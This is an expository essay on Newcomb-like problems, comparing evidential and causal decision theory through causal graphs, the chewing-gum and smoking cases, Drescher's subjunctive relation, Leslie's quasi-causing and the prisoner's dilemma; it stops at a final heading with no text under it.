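# Whether causal models can represent subjunctive dependence in Newcomb-like problems

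## What are Newcomb-like problems, and what does a causal model say about them?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and desires. In a Newcomb-like problem, the agent's choice is evidence about a fact that affects the outcome but that the choice does not cause. The fact may be a prediction made yesterday, a gene the agent was born with, or another player's move in a closed room. The physicist William Newcomb devised the first such problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Philosophers have argued about it ever since because two decision rules that agree in most everyday choices give opposite answers to it.

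Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, as measured by probabilities conditional on the act. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act it expects to have the best effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Some writers find both rules unsatisfactory. The computer scientist Gary Drescher held that an act can stand in a "subjunctive relation" to a state of affairs, meaning that the state would hold if one acted that way, and that this relation can rightly guide a choice even if the act does not cause the state. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, put a similar idea into a causal graph by adding a node for the result of the agent's own computation. Both proposals respond to a difficulty that already appears in ordinary causal graphs, which lack this node.

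### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already studied the agent and predicted the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents. The agent knows all this and wants only to get as much money as possible.

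| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever choice people make. The expected value of an act is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. EDT takes the weights from the probability of each prediction given the act, and Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) has the two sums:

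- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends taking one box, by a wide margin. It would still do so if the predictor were much less accurate. If she is right with probability *r*, one box is worth $1,000,000*r* and two boxes are worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000*r*, so one box is worth more whenever *r* exceeds 0.5005.

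CDT uses the same probability *q* that the opaque box is full for either act, because the act has no influence on the box's contents. Taking only the opaque box is then worth $1,000,000*q*, and taking both is worth $1,000,000*q* + $1,000. The $1,000 difference does not depend on *q*, so CDT recommends taking both boxes however likely the agent thinks the opaque box is to be full, and the agent does not need to know how accurate the predictor is.

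One can reach the same verdict without probabilities. If the opaque box is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. These are the only two cases, and taking both boxes is better in each, so decision theorists say that it *dominates* taking only the opaque box.

Dominance reasoning is unreliable, though, unless the cases are independent of the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that she will either pass the exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort either way, and that she therefore shouldn't study. She overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the whole dispute between the two theories to the kind of independence that dominance requires. If the act must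 leave the *probability* of each case unchanged, dominance doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem any more than to the student's, since taking one box makes a full box far more probable. If the act must only have no *causal influence* on which case obtains, dominance applies, since the predictor left before the agent chose.

Each side has an argument it considers nearly decisive. Two-boxers ask the agent to imagine a well-wishing friend who can see into the opaque box. Whatever the friend sees, she will hope the agent takes both boxes, so the agent already knows what a fully informed adviser would say. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box got $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who took both got $1,000. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* replies for the two-boxers that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but flying business class doesn't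 make them rich. On this view, the one-boxers were lucky to face a full box and then left $1,000 behind. After more than fifty years there is no consensus. Neither argument has much force for someone who doesn't already share the notion of independence it relies on, and the business-class comparison assumes outright that only causal influence counts.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph turns "holding fixed whatever the act does not cause" into a definite calculation. The graph consists of variables joined by arrows, each running from a direct cause to its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that "direct" is relative to the variables in the graph, since adding an intermediate variable may replace one arrow with two.

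Three variables are enough to show how it works. Yudkowsky borrows from the computer scientist Judea Pearl a graph about what makes a sidewalk slippery, and part of that graph concerns only the season, the sprinkler and the rain. The season influences whether the sprinkler runs and whether it rains. Neither of those influences the other. Each variable has an equation:

- Season ← *u*₁
- Sprinkler ← *f*(Season, *u*₂)
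- Rain ← *g*(Season, *u*₃)

The sign ← means that the left side is computed from the right, not the reverse. The *u* terms, called *error terms*, represent influences on a variable that the model leaves out, such as the gardener's mood in the case of the sprinkler. They are the only source of randomness in the model, so once they have values, the equations determine everything else.

Suppose half the year is dry season and half is wet. The sprinkler runs on 80 percent of days in the dry season and 10 percent in the wet season. Rain falls on 10 percent of days in the dry season and 60 percent in the wet season, or 35 percent of days over the whole year.

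Suppose you do not know the season, and you see the sprinkler running. This raises the probability of the dry season from 50 to about 89 percent, so the probability of rain falls from 35 to about 16 percent. This is *conditioning*, in which you leave the model unchanged and consider only the days when the sprinkler was on.

Suppose instead that you switch the sprinkler on yourself. This is an *intervention*, which Pearl's followers also call surgery. To model this, you replace the sprinkler's equation with "Sprinkler ← on", which removes the arrow from the season to the sprinkler, and leave the other equations unchanged. Nothing in this small graph is downstream of the sprinkler, so nothing else changes and the probability of rain remains 35 percent. Unlike seeing the sprinkler run, switching it on yourself gives you no evidence about the season. If you could set the season, both the sprinkler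 and the rain would respond, because both are downstream of it.

With *P*(*x* | *a*) for conditioning and *P*(*x* | do(*a*)) for intervention, the two decision theories differ in a single place:

- EDT: value of act *a* = sum over outcomes *x* of utility(*x*) × *P*(*x* | *a*)
- CDT: value of act *a* = sum over outcomes *x* of utility(*x*) × *P*(*x* | do(*a*))

Once you know that it is the dry season, learning whether the sprinkler is on doesn't change the probability of rain, which is 10 percent either way. The season *screens off* the sprinkler from the rain. In general, C screens off B from A when the probability of A given both B and C equals its probability given C alone.

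The *Markov condition* extends this to every variable in a graph. Given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything except its effects. Yudkowsky's version of the condition requires all the error terms to be independent of one another. In a graph without loops, this guarantees the screening off.

In his example of a failure, someone rolls a die, writes down the number, and sends sealed copies to Mongolia and Neptune. At each place, a confederate rolls another die and adds the result to the number in the envelope. A careless modeller might draw a separate graph for each place and leave the unknown envelope number in the error terms. The two sums would then be independent in the model. But if the sum in Mongolia is 10, the envelope number must be at least 4, so the sum on Neptune must be at least 5. The Markov condition fails because both error terms contain the same number.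 The modeller can fix this by giving the envelope number its own node, with an arrow to each sum. The repaired graph still has no arrow between the two sums, but it correctly represents them as correlated.

### Two kinds of "if"

Conditioning and intervention have rough counterparts in ordinary speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) uses a well-known pair of sentences about President Kennedy's assassination. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is an *indicative* conditional, and it is true because somebody killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a *subjunctive* conditional, and it is false if Oswald acted alone. To evaluate the indicative, we add the "if" part to what we know about the actual world and see what follows, as in conditioning. To evaluate the subjunctive, we suppose that events had gone differently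 and ask what would have happened, as in intervention.

Causal graphs can be used to test subjunctive conditionals. To find out whether C would be true if A were, we cut the arrows into A, set A to true, recompute everything downstream, and check C. Cutting the arrows rules out what philosophers call *backtracking*, which is reasoning from the supposition back to what must have led up to it.

The two kinds of conditional warrant different levels of confidence when applied to the boxes. With a 99 percent accurate predictor, the indicative "If I take only the opaque box, the million is in it" warrants 99 percent confidence. On the usual reading, the subjunctive "If I were to take only the opaque box, the million would be in it" warrants only confidence *q*, as does "If I were to take both, the million would be in it". Robert Stalnaker proposed in a 1972 letter that expected utility should use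 the probabilities of subjunctives like these. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed his proposal into one of the first versions of CDT.

English allows readings other than this one. Suppose a cautious friend was sitting on the edge of a roof and has stepped safely away. We can say that if he had jumped, he would have fallen to his death, or that if he had jumped, he would have put a net there first. The second sentence backtracks, but it is still intelligible. An agent in front of the boxes might likewise say, "If I took just the one, I would be the kind of person for whom the predictor fills it." The choice between one box and two therefore depends on the rule for which facts to hold fixed when supposing the act, not on the subjunctive mood alone. Surgery on a causal graph is one such rule.

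### The chewing-gum case

If backtracking is so natural, why not allow it? The standard answer is a family of cases in which it seems to give foolish advice. Yudkowsky's version concerns chewing gum and a gene that he names CGTA. People with the gene tend to chew gum, and they also tend to die of throat abscesses. The gum does not cause the abscesses. It gives some protection against them, as these death rates show:

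| | Chews gum | Does not chew |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Chewing is the better act in both rows. The death rate among chewers as a whole depends also on how many of them carry the gene. Suppose that 95 percent of chewers have it and 5 percent of abstainers do. Then the overall rates are:

- Chewers: 0.95 × 89% + 0.05 × 8% ≈ 85%
- Abstainers: 0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 11% ≈ 15%

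Hearing that a friend has taken up gum would be terrible news. An agent who follows EDT, and who knows nothing else about her genes, compares 85 percent with 15 percent and does not chew. An agent who follows CDT cuts the arrow from the gene to the chewing, so she uses the same probability of having the gene for both acts. If that probability is *g*, chewing lowers her risk of death by 3 + 7*g* percentage points. With *g* at one half, her risk is 48.5 percent if she chews and 55 percent if she does not. She chews, because refusing would give up real protection just to avoid evidence that she has the gene, and most people agree with her in this case.

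A live scientific dispute once had nearly this form. In the late 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher urged his colleagues to take seriously the hypothesis that a gene inclines people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Richard Jeffrey, in *Decision*, puts numbers to it. A smoker gives 30 percent probability to having the bad form of the gene. Those who have it keep smoking with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2; for the rest the figures are 0.5 and 0.01. Smoking does no harm whatever in this model, and still the probability of cancer is 9.3 percent for a smoker who continues and 2.5 percent for one who quits. Tell the smoker which form of the gene she has, and the gap closes. It is 20 percent either way, or 1 percent either way. (Smoking does in fact cause cancer, which is why Yudkowsky chose chewing gum for his example.)

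### One shape, two intuitions

Newcomb's problem has a graph too. In Yudkowsky's drawing the predictor examines the agent's state of mind at seven in the morning and fills the box or leaves it empty, and at eight the agent chooses. The state of mind is a cause of the choice and, by way of the prediction, of the contents of the box. Set beside the gum case, the arrows run as follows:

- Newcomb: state of mind → choice → payoff, and state of mind → contents of the box → payoff
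- Gum: gene → chewing → life or death, and gene → susceptibility → life or death

Yudkowsky's graph of Newcomb's problem has a separate node for the prediction, and his graph of the gene problem has an arrow directly from the gene to the abscesses. The two graphs have the same structure if we merge the prediction with the contents of the box and add a node for the bodily susceptibility that the gene produces. These changes don't alter any probability in either problem. In both graphs, a common cause then influences the act and a hidden fact, and no arrow runs from the act to the hidden fact.

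Surgery therefore has the same effect in both. Evaluating the choice of boxes means cutting the arrow from the state of mind into the choice, which leaves the contents of the box unchanged. An agent who knows that he follows CDT and that the predictor has noticed this will even conclude that the box is empty. He then takes both boxes, because that gets him $1,000 instead of nothing.

It might seem that EDT does better at telling the two cases apart, but it too treats them alike. Ellery Eells defended EDT against the medical cases with what philosophers call the *tickle defence*. Before the agent chews, she notices that she wants to. That craving (the "tickle") already tells her whatever the act could tell her about her genes, so it screens off the act from the gene, and she may as well chew. Eells accepted that the same reasoning leads to two boxes in Newcomb's problem, once the agent knows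 the beliefs and desires that the predictor went by. The defence needs an agent with good insight into her own motives. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory notes, it can also break down where the predictor knows more about the agent's deliberation than the agent does. Even where it works, it does not separate the cases:

| Rule | Newcomb's problem | Chewing gum |
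|---|---|---|
| EDT, common cause unknown | One box | Abstain |
| EDT, common cause known by introspection | Two boxes | Chew |
| CDT | Two boxes | Chew |

A good many people would like to take one box and chew the gum. None of these rules gives them both.

In his original paper, Nozick saw the difficulty. He was a two-boxer, and he asked one-boxers what makes it right to abandon dominance in Newcomb's problem but follow it in cases like the gum case, where nearly everyone chooses the dominant act. But he added, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, that if they could name no difference, "one should not rush to conclude that one should perform the dominant action". Someone who argues from a clear case to an unclear one must also explain why only one of them is clear. Gibbard and Harper saw no need for such an explanation. They remarked in passing that Newcomb's problem has the same structure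 as their own example of this family, in which King Solomon wonders whether to send for another man's wife. As far as their causal graphs go, the two problems do have the same structure.

Jeffrey came to doubt that these were decisions. He suggests that a smoker who believes Fisher's hypothesis is less deciding whether to smoke than finding out what her genes have already determined. Nozick's question would then no longer need an answer, but much ordinary deliberation would also fail to count as decision-making, since Jeffrey concedes that it too is a matter of discovering what one is already inclined to do.

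Yudkowsky offers a first difference between the two problems that a causal theorist can recognise. If an agent who follows CDT could bind himself before the predictor looks, he would gladly bind himself to take one box, because his resolution would help cause the predictor to fill that box. He would see no point in binding himself to avoid gum, because no resolution can change his genes. The two graphs have the same shape, but the agent can sometimes set the top node only in Newcomb's problem.

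Defenders of CDT can accept all of this. They reply that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, and still irrational to take one box when the time comes to choose and the contents are settled. This reply is consistent, so a full answer to Nozick would have to show that the difference matters to the choice at eight o'clock, after the predictor has gone, when the only arrows out of the choice lead to the payoff. Either some relation other than causation connects that choice to the contents of the box, as Drescher thought, or the graph has left out a variable, as the careless modeller left out the envelope.

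## What is a subjunctive relation, and how does it explain one-boxing?

In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) approaches Newcomb's problem through an older puzzle about how anyone can have a choice in a mechanical universe. He gave a shorter version of the argument in a conference talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009). His case for taking one box is based on his account of choice, so this section explains that account first.

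### Choosing in a deterministic world

Drescher imagines a simulated world of simple creatures. A program fixes the starting conditions and the rule for computing each moment from the one before, so only one history is possible. One creature has fruit to its right and a cliff edge to its left. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and would fall if it moved left. It prefers the fruit and moves right.

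On Drescher's account, this creature has made a choice. Choosing is a kind of computation in which a machine works out what would be the case under each available act, then picks the act whose results it prefers. That computation took place even though the program settled its outcome in advance, just as a calculator adds up a column of figures even though the total is already determined. Clark, in his 2006 review *Good and Real*, quotes Drescher making the same point about a motor, which exerts force even if physics settled long ago that it would turn.

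Drescher's slogan is that inalterability does not imply futility, meaning that choosing is useful even if the future cannot be changed. A creature that reasoned "whatever will happen will happen" and acted at random would miss more fruit and fall off more cliffs than one that chose its actions. Anyone designing creatures to reach their goals would therefore build them to choose, and natural selection would favour the same design.

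One reader of the transcript objected that even the slogan is too great a concession. Determinism rules out the combination of these laws, this earlier state and a different act, but it doesn't follow that the different act is impossible on its own. The reader also saw no sense in calling an act inalterable when it depends on the agent's choice, but granted that the main argument survives the correction. That seems right, because Drescher needs only the claim that it is useful to think about acts one will not perform.

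The creature's thought about the cliff is such a case. It never moves left, so the "if" part of "if I moved left, I would fall" is false, and given the program it was always going to be false. The thought is still true, and it is part of the reason the creature doesn't fall. Drescher calls the link between act and result in such a thought the "would be-if" relation, or subjunctive relation. He wants an account of "would" that is right for an agent who is choosing. He mentions the formal accounts that David Lewis and Judea Pearl had proposed, but doubts that either has to be the right one for this purpose.

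### The raised hand

In the fruit and cliff examples, what would be the case if the creature acted is the same as what the act would cause, but the two differ in Drescher's next example.

Assume that the universe is deterministic, so that each total state allows only one future. Drescher defines a predicate P that is true of a total state if and only if the laws of physics, applied to that state, lead to his right hand being up exactly a billion years later. P was either true or false of the actual state of the universe a billion years ago, and nothing anyone does today will change which.

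Suppose that, on a whim, Drescher wants P to have been true of that ancient state. He only has to raise his hand. The laws lead from the ancient state to the present, where his hand is up, so P was true. If he wants P to have been false instead, he keeps his hand down, and P was false.

By raising his hand, the agent hasn't changed the past, or caused it in the normal sense in which causes come before their effects. Drescher thinks of causal relations as specifying how the universe computes its later states from its earlier ones, and that computation runs from the ancient state to the hand. But if the agent kept his hand down because nobody can change the past, he would give up something he wanted for the same bad reason as a fatalist. Drescher concludes that the agent has exactly as much choice about the ancient truth of P as about his hand, since both were settled long ago and both would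 have been different if he had chosen differently.

P is a fact about the remote past, although it can look like a trick of definition because it is defined in terms of a hand. Every ancient state of which P is true differs physically from every ancient state of which it is false. A being with complete knowledge and enough computing power could have checked at the time whether P was true.

A more serious worry is that, in a deterministic universe, nobody can fully follow CDT's rule of holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Suppose you are 99 percent sure that some deterministic theory is true, and 50 percent sure that the ancient state was one from which that theory leads to your hand staying down. Now suppose that you raise your hand. Under this supposition, the theory and such an ancient state cannot both hold, so their probabilities can add up to at most 100 percent. They began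 at 149 percent, so at least one must fall, although your hand causes neither the laws nor the ancient past.

Lewis's account holds the past fixed until just before the act, when a small local violation of the laws occurs, whereas Drescher holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary. Everyday supposing also varies the past a little. *Why would you do that?*, a discussion on the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's blog, gives the example of supposing that one's shirt were pink, which means imagining a different choice of shirt that morning. This changes only the recent past, but if the universe is deterministic and the laws stay fixed, a different shirt this morning requires a different state of the universe at every earlier time, even a billion years ago.

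Adam Elga has challenged CDT on this ground, and Melissa Fusco sets out his argument while defending CDT against it. An agent who is confident of a deterministic theory must bet either for it or against it, and she should bet for it. Suppose, though, that whenever she imagines doing something she will not do, she takes the laws to be different. Then the bet against the theory, which she is about to refuse, also looks like a winner, because placing it would have made the theory false. She can avoid this by holding the laws fixed, but then the past varies with her act, and so does anything a predictor learned from the past. Elga argues that no way of supposing an act recommends the right bet and also recommends taking both boxes in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on the same laws. This is still disputed, but anyone who rejects Drescher's treatment of the raised hand has to say what else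 would have been different.

### From the hand to the boxes

In Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, a benefactor takes a detailed snapshot of the agent and the surroundings a few minutes before the choice and runs a simulation from it, faster than real time. He puts the million in the opaque box if and only if the simulated agent takes that box alone. Drescher admits that this is physically implausible and requires more than determinism, but it is logically possible. It is possible only if the box is opaque, because if the agent could see inside, the benefactor would need to know the contents to run the simulation, and the contents depend on its result.

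The reasoning then has two steps:

- If I were to take only the opaque box, the state at the time of the snapshot would have been one that leads, by physical law, to my taking only that box.
- If the state had been like that, the simulation would have come out that way, and the benefactor would have put in the million.

Ordinary causation, running forwards in time, covers the second step. The first is the raised hand over again, with a few minutes in place of a billion years. So the agent takes one box for the sake of the million, just as Drescher raised his hand for the sake of P. Clark reports the book's name for such a link, a "subjunctive means-end relation". The act is the means and the state of affairs is the end, and the one need not cause the other. (Clark adds that the book leads up to it with an example about crossing a street, and that the idea had not become intuitive to him on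 a first reading.)

Drescher agrees with the two-boxer that the contents of the box will not change, whatever the agent does. But he denies that they would therefore have been the same if the agent had chosen differently. The friend who can see into the box reports only that the contents are settled, and the ancient state was settled too.

Two-boxers often say that the benefactor has rigged the game against rational people, like an examiner who gives marks only for wrong answers, so that a good student fails even though her answers are right. Drescher replies that the student doesn't know about the rigging, whereas the agent does and can take it into account. A two-boxer can accept this and say that the information comes too late to be of use, because the benefactor has already taken the snapshot. Whether it comes too late depends on whether the first of the two steps is sound. The two sides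 disagree about that step, so the exam comparison doesn't settle the dispute, and the argument for one-boxing has to rest on the example of the raised hand.

### When the million is in plain view

Drescher then makes both boxes transparent. The predictor simulates the agent, presuming that she sees a million dollars in the large box. If the simulated agent takes only that box, the predictor puts the million in the real one. If she takes both, he leaves it empty. The presumption avoids circularity because the predictor no longer has to know the simulation's result to run it. In a later forum comment, collected in *All of Gary_Drescher's Comments + Replies*, Drescher stresses that the predictor needs to find out what the agent would do if she saw the million, and need not foresee what she actually does.

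Suppose she walks in and sees the million in the large box. Drescher claims that she should still leave the thousand behind, because if she took both boxes, the large one would be empty. In that case, the earlier state would have been one that leads her to take both when she sees a million, and the predictor would have left the large box empty. Drescher's claim is consistent with the box being full and staying full, just as a person looking at a lit lamp can truly say that it would be dark if the fuse had blown.

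In this case, Drescher disagrees with both standard theories. An agent who follows CDT still takes both boxes. An agent who follows EDT now does the same, because she has seen the million and gives it probability 1 whichever act she considers. She therefore compares $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking one.

Schwarz thinks that taking both is the rational choice here, since it guarantees the agent $1,000 more than she would otherwise get. He grants that the people who choose irrationally mostly end up far richer. Some figures show by how much. Let the predictor be right 99 percent of the time about what each person would do on seeing a million, and let everyone who finds the large box empty take both. Then the averages are:

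- Those who would leave the thousand: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Those who would take both: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Drescher relies on this kind of comparison, with a predictor who is always right. He says that his advice is too counterintuitive to establish in a short talk, and asks the audience only to notice that people who accept it fare better than people who don't. His argument is harder to make with an imperfect predictor. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, one in a hundred people who would take both boxes sees the million and leaves with more money than anyone else.

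Drescher goes further in the book. In a version with two simulations, the agent finds the large box empty because of a random event. He argues that she should still leave the thousand, for the sake of the million she would have had if the event had gone the other way. In his view, she should reason from the probabilities before the event, even though she knows how it turned out. Readers who accept his arguments up to the transparent boxes may well reject this one.

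### Correlation, or causation renamed?

Drescher intends the subjunctive relation to be broader than causation but narrower than correlation. It includes every case in which an act would cause a result, because the result would then be the case if one so acted. Those are the usual cases, but the relation also includes the hand and box examples, where the link isn't causal. But correlation is not enough. Chewing gum and the gene CGTA are correlated in the population, but it doesn't follow that a particular agent would lack the gene if she refused the gum.

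Peter McCluskey agrees with Drescher about one-boxing but questioned his explanation. In his review *Good and Real* (2009), he wrote that the subjunctive relation behaves a lot like a causal one, and that he couldn't see why it should count as more than a correlation unless it is equivalent to causation. Wei Dai, who was working on his own decision theory, quoted the passage and said he had the same difficulty. It also bothered him that neither evidential nor causal decision theorists had seen any need to answer Drescher.

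The transparent boxes are good evidence that the relation is not the correlation that EDT uses. Once the agent has seen the million, her act and the contents of the box are no longer correlated given what she knows, yet Drescher's advice stays the same. McCluskey could answer that a correlation remains across everyone who enters the room, and that Drescher merely ignores what the agent has learned since. That may be a fair description of his procedure, but the procedure requires more than ignoring information. An agent surrounded by correlations has to know which of them to act on and how much of her knowledge to set aside, and Drescher introduced the subjunctive relation to settle this. McCluskey can still fairly demand a rule for picking out the right correlations.

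McCluskey prefers to call the relation causal. He says that choosing one box causes the money to be in it. He thinks this should stop seeming paradoxical once we distinguish when someone makes a choice from when she notices that it is irrevocable. If the agent had in effect chosen before the predictor looked, the causation runs forwards in time as usual. This is plausible for many real predictions, since people often make up their minds before they know it. It is less helpful to an agent who is still deliberating in front of the boxes. It also doesn't fit the example of the raised hand, because nobody made that choice a billion years ago.

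One could also make the relation causal by redefining "cause". In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow reports Huw Price's view that decisions made with foreknowledge should push causal theorists towards a subjectivist theory of causation. Gallow disagrees and holds that such decisions raise no new problem for CDT. If a cause were just something a deliberating agent may treat as a means, Drescher's link would be causal by definition, and his disagreement with McCluskey would be about vocabulary.

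There is still a reason to keep both terms. Suppose an intruder the predictor hadn't anticipated seizes the agent's arm and forces her to take one box. If taking one box caused the million to be there, it shouldn't matter who moved the arm. But it matters a great deal, because the predictor simulated the agent's choice, and an act that doesn't come from that choice has no bearing on what he put in the box.

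### Leslie's replicas

The philosopher John Leslie described a very similar relation fifteen years before Drescher's book. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), he imagines crossing a plain and coming to what looks like a gigantic mirror. He pushes against it and feels flesh, and concludes that the universe must be symmetrical and deterministic and that the figure opposite is his double. When Leslie throws a stone and kills a bird, the double kills another at the same moment. Leslie doesn't cause the second death, because the double throws the second stone, but he can ensure it by throwing his own. He calls this "quasi-causing" and insists that it is more than having evidence about the double, because if he were to throw, the double would throw too.

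Quasi-causing is reciprocal, in that Leslie and the double each quasi-cause the other to throw. Ordinary causation doesn't run both ways between the same two events, and a causal graph with arrows in both directions would contain a loop. This is a better reason not to call the relation causation than any in Drescher's talk.

To explain Newcomb's problem, Leslie supposes that a Professor Laplace has a computer model of Leslie that develops faster than Leslie does. If Leslie took both boxes, he would quasi-cause the model to have already taken both. The professor would have noted the model's choice and left the opaque box empty, which is ordinary causation. Drescher's explanation has the same two steps, but it relies on the laws that connect an earlier state to a later act rather than on the likeness between two choosers.

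Likeness comes in degrees, so quasi-causing does too. Leslie would still take one box if voltage irregularities made the professor's model go wrong 8 percent of the time, and he sees no reason to choose differently if the model erred because it was crude. He says he would take one box even if the predictor were right only 60 percent of the time, a case in which Nozick had presumed that everyone would take both. (One box would then be worth $600,000 on average, and two boxes $401,000.) For comparison, he describes an actor who tries to copy his every move and sometimes slips. This is imperfect causation, but no sensible person would disregard it for that reason.

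Leslie also limits quasi-causing, and one of his limits applies directly to the gum problem. In his first example, two people each swallow twenty aspirins, one expecting a cure and the other hoping to die. Nothing they have in common explains why they act alike, so neither quasi-causes what the other does. In his second example, identical twins have genes that incline them to smoke and to develop a disease. One twin's smoking may quasi-cause the other twin to smoke, but it doesn't quasi-cause the disease or the genes. According to Leslie, quasi-causing extends to behaviour that has similar causes, but never to those causes themselves. He can therefore take one box, because the model's choice is behaviour, and also chew the gum, because the gene is a cause. Neither EDT nor CDT gives both answers.

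Leslie mostly asserts this limit rather than arguing for it, and Drescher's example is a counterexample to it. The state of the universe a billion years ago is a cause of the raised hand, not a replica of anybody's behaviour, and Leslie says we cannot quasi-cause such things. Now suppose that, under the laws and in the circumstances, a gene leads everyone who has it to decide to chew gum, while everyone who lacks it decides not to. If Drescher is right about the hand, the same steps show that an agent who refused the gum would have lacked the gene, so Drescher seems committed to refusing.

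The gum case with its original figures is different, because 5 percent of those who abstain have the gene. Some past states lead a carrier to abstain, so the argument from the hand doesn't establish what would be true if the agent abstained. The same problem arises with a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, since some past states lead to a mistaken prediction. Drescher needs a way to distinguish imperfect connections that should guide a choice from those that should not.

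Drescher acknowledges that he has no formal theory of the "would be-if" relation, which he says a fully convincing case would need. His talk instead offers what he calls intuition pumps, thought experiments meant to draw out a judgement about particular cases. He allows that the account in the book could be seen as a modified evidentialism, and says that the work of Yudkowsky and others may lead to something more rigorous. By the time of the talk he had also proposed a "metacircular" decision theory, which Yudkowsky restated in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. In the forum comments, where he discusses Yudkowsky's theory and its rivals in some detail, Drescher writes that he knows of no worked-out theory that he finds convincing.

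## How does the relation explain cooperation without influence?

In the later part of the *Transcript*, Drescher turns to a case that needs no superhuman predictor, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each write down "cooperate" or "defect", and neither learns the other's move until both have finished. Each player cares only about her own money. They will not play again, and nothing else depends on what they write. Drescher's payoffs are:

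| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $99 each | You $0, other $100 |
| You defect | You $100, other $0 | $1 each |

In standard game theory, defecting is rational by the same dominance reasoning that supports taking both boxes. Your move has no influence on the other player's, and defecting gets you $1 more whether she cooperates ($100 instead of $99) or defects ($1 instead of nothing). She can reason the same way, so two players who accept the argument get $1 each when they could have had $99 each.

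### Two solvers of one problem

Drescher assumes that both players can find the correct answer, meaning the move that maximises a player's own expected payoff. Each also knows that the other can find it, knows that the other knows this, and so on. He compares this with addition. You can work out what a competent person will write for 47 plus 38 by doing the sum yourself, without influencing her.

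Drescher applies the same idea to the dilemma. If you, as a correct solver, were to cooperate, then cooperating would be what correct solvers do here, and the other player would cooperate too. If you were to defect, so would she. You are therefore choosing between $99 and $1, and you cooperate for the sake of her cooperation, which you don't cause. Drescher notes that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter calls the underlying assumption *superrationality*. Ordinary game theory assumes that players are rational and know each other to be rational. A superrational player also assumes that they will all reach the same conclusion she does, so she compares only the outcomes in which everyone makes the same move.

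The comparison with addition has a weak point. If you had written 86, you would have made a mistake, and the other person would still have written 85. Someone who thinks that defecting is correct can likewise say that if you cooperated in the dilemma, you would have made a mistake, and the other player would still defect. Drescher can reach his conclusion only by holding fixed that you are a correct solver and letting the correct answer vary with your move.

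Drescher has some reason to treat the two cases differently, since the sum of 47 and 38 doesn't depend on what anyone writes, whereas the best move in the dilemma depends on what the other solver does. But this makes the correct answer depend on how we read "would". If the other solver's move is held fixed, only defecting can be correct, because if cooperating were correct she would cooperate and you would do better by defecting. If her move varies with yours, only cooperating can be correct, because two defectors get $1 each and two cooperators get $99 each. Both readings are self-consistent, so shared competence doesn't establish the subjunctive relation between the two moves. Drescher needs the example of the raised hand, or something like it, to show that his reading is the right one for a person making a choice.

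### How alike must the players be?

The arithmetic doesn't require perfect agreement. Let *q* now stand for the probability that the other player's move matches yours, whichever move you make. Then the two moves are worth:

- Cooperate: *q* × $99 + (1 − *q*) × $0 = 99*q*
- Defect: *q* × $1 + (1 − *q*) × $100 = 100 − 99*q*

Cooperating is worth more than defecting when *q* exceeds 100/198, or about 0.505. If *q* is 0.6, cooperating is worth $59.40 and defecting $40.60. The game's payoffs are unusually favourable to cooperation. If joint cooperation paid $3 each, joint defection $1 each, and a lone defector got $5 while her partner got nothing, *q* would have to exceed 5/7, or about 0.714.

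A single *q* can mislead if the other player's move is independent of yours. Suppose that 90 percent of people cooperate, whoever they are playing with. Cooperators then find a matching move 90 percent of the time, but defectors find one only 10 percent of the time. Cooperating is worth $89.10 and defecting is worth $90.10. In Drescher's game, cooperating is worth more than defecting only if the probability that the other player cooperates is higher by more than 1/99, or about one percentage point, when you cooperate than when you defect.

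Agents who follow EDT and agents who follow Drescher can use the same *q* and do the same calculations, but they disagree about why *q* matters. For EDT, it matters because your cooperating would be evidence that the other player cooperates, while for Drescher, it measures how confident you should be that the other player would make the same move if you made it.

This disagreement can affect what a player chooses. Suppose both players have drunk from a bottle that may contain a drug that makes people compliant, so their moves match 80 percent of the time. An EDT agent who can't tell whether the drug has affected her will cooperate, because cooperating is evidence that the other player drank the drug and will cooperate too. Drescher's argument gives her no reason to cooperate, because the moves match due to the drug and not because the players are solving the same problem. Leslie, who allowed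 that one twin's smoking could quasi-cause the other's, might side with EDT.

### Lewis's two prisoners

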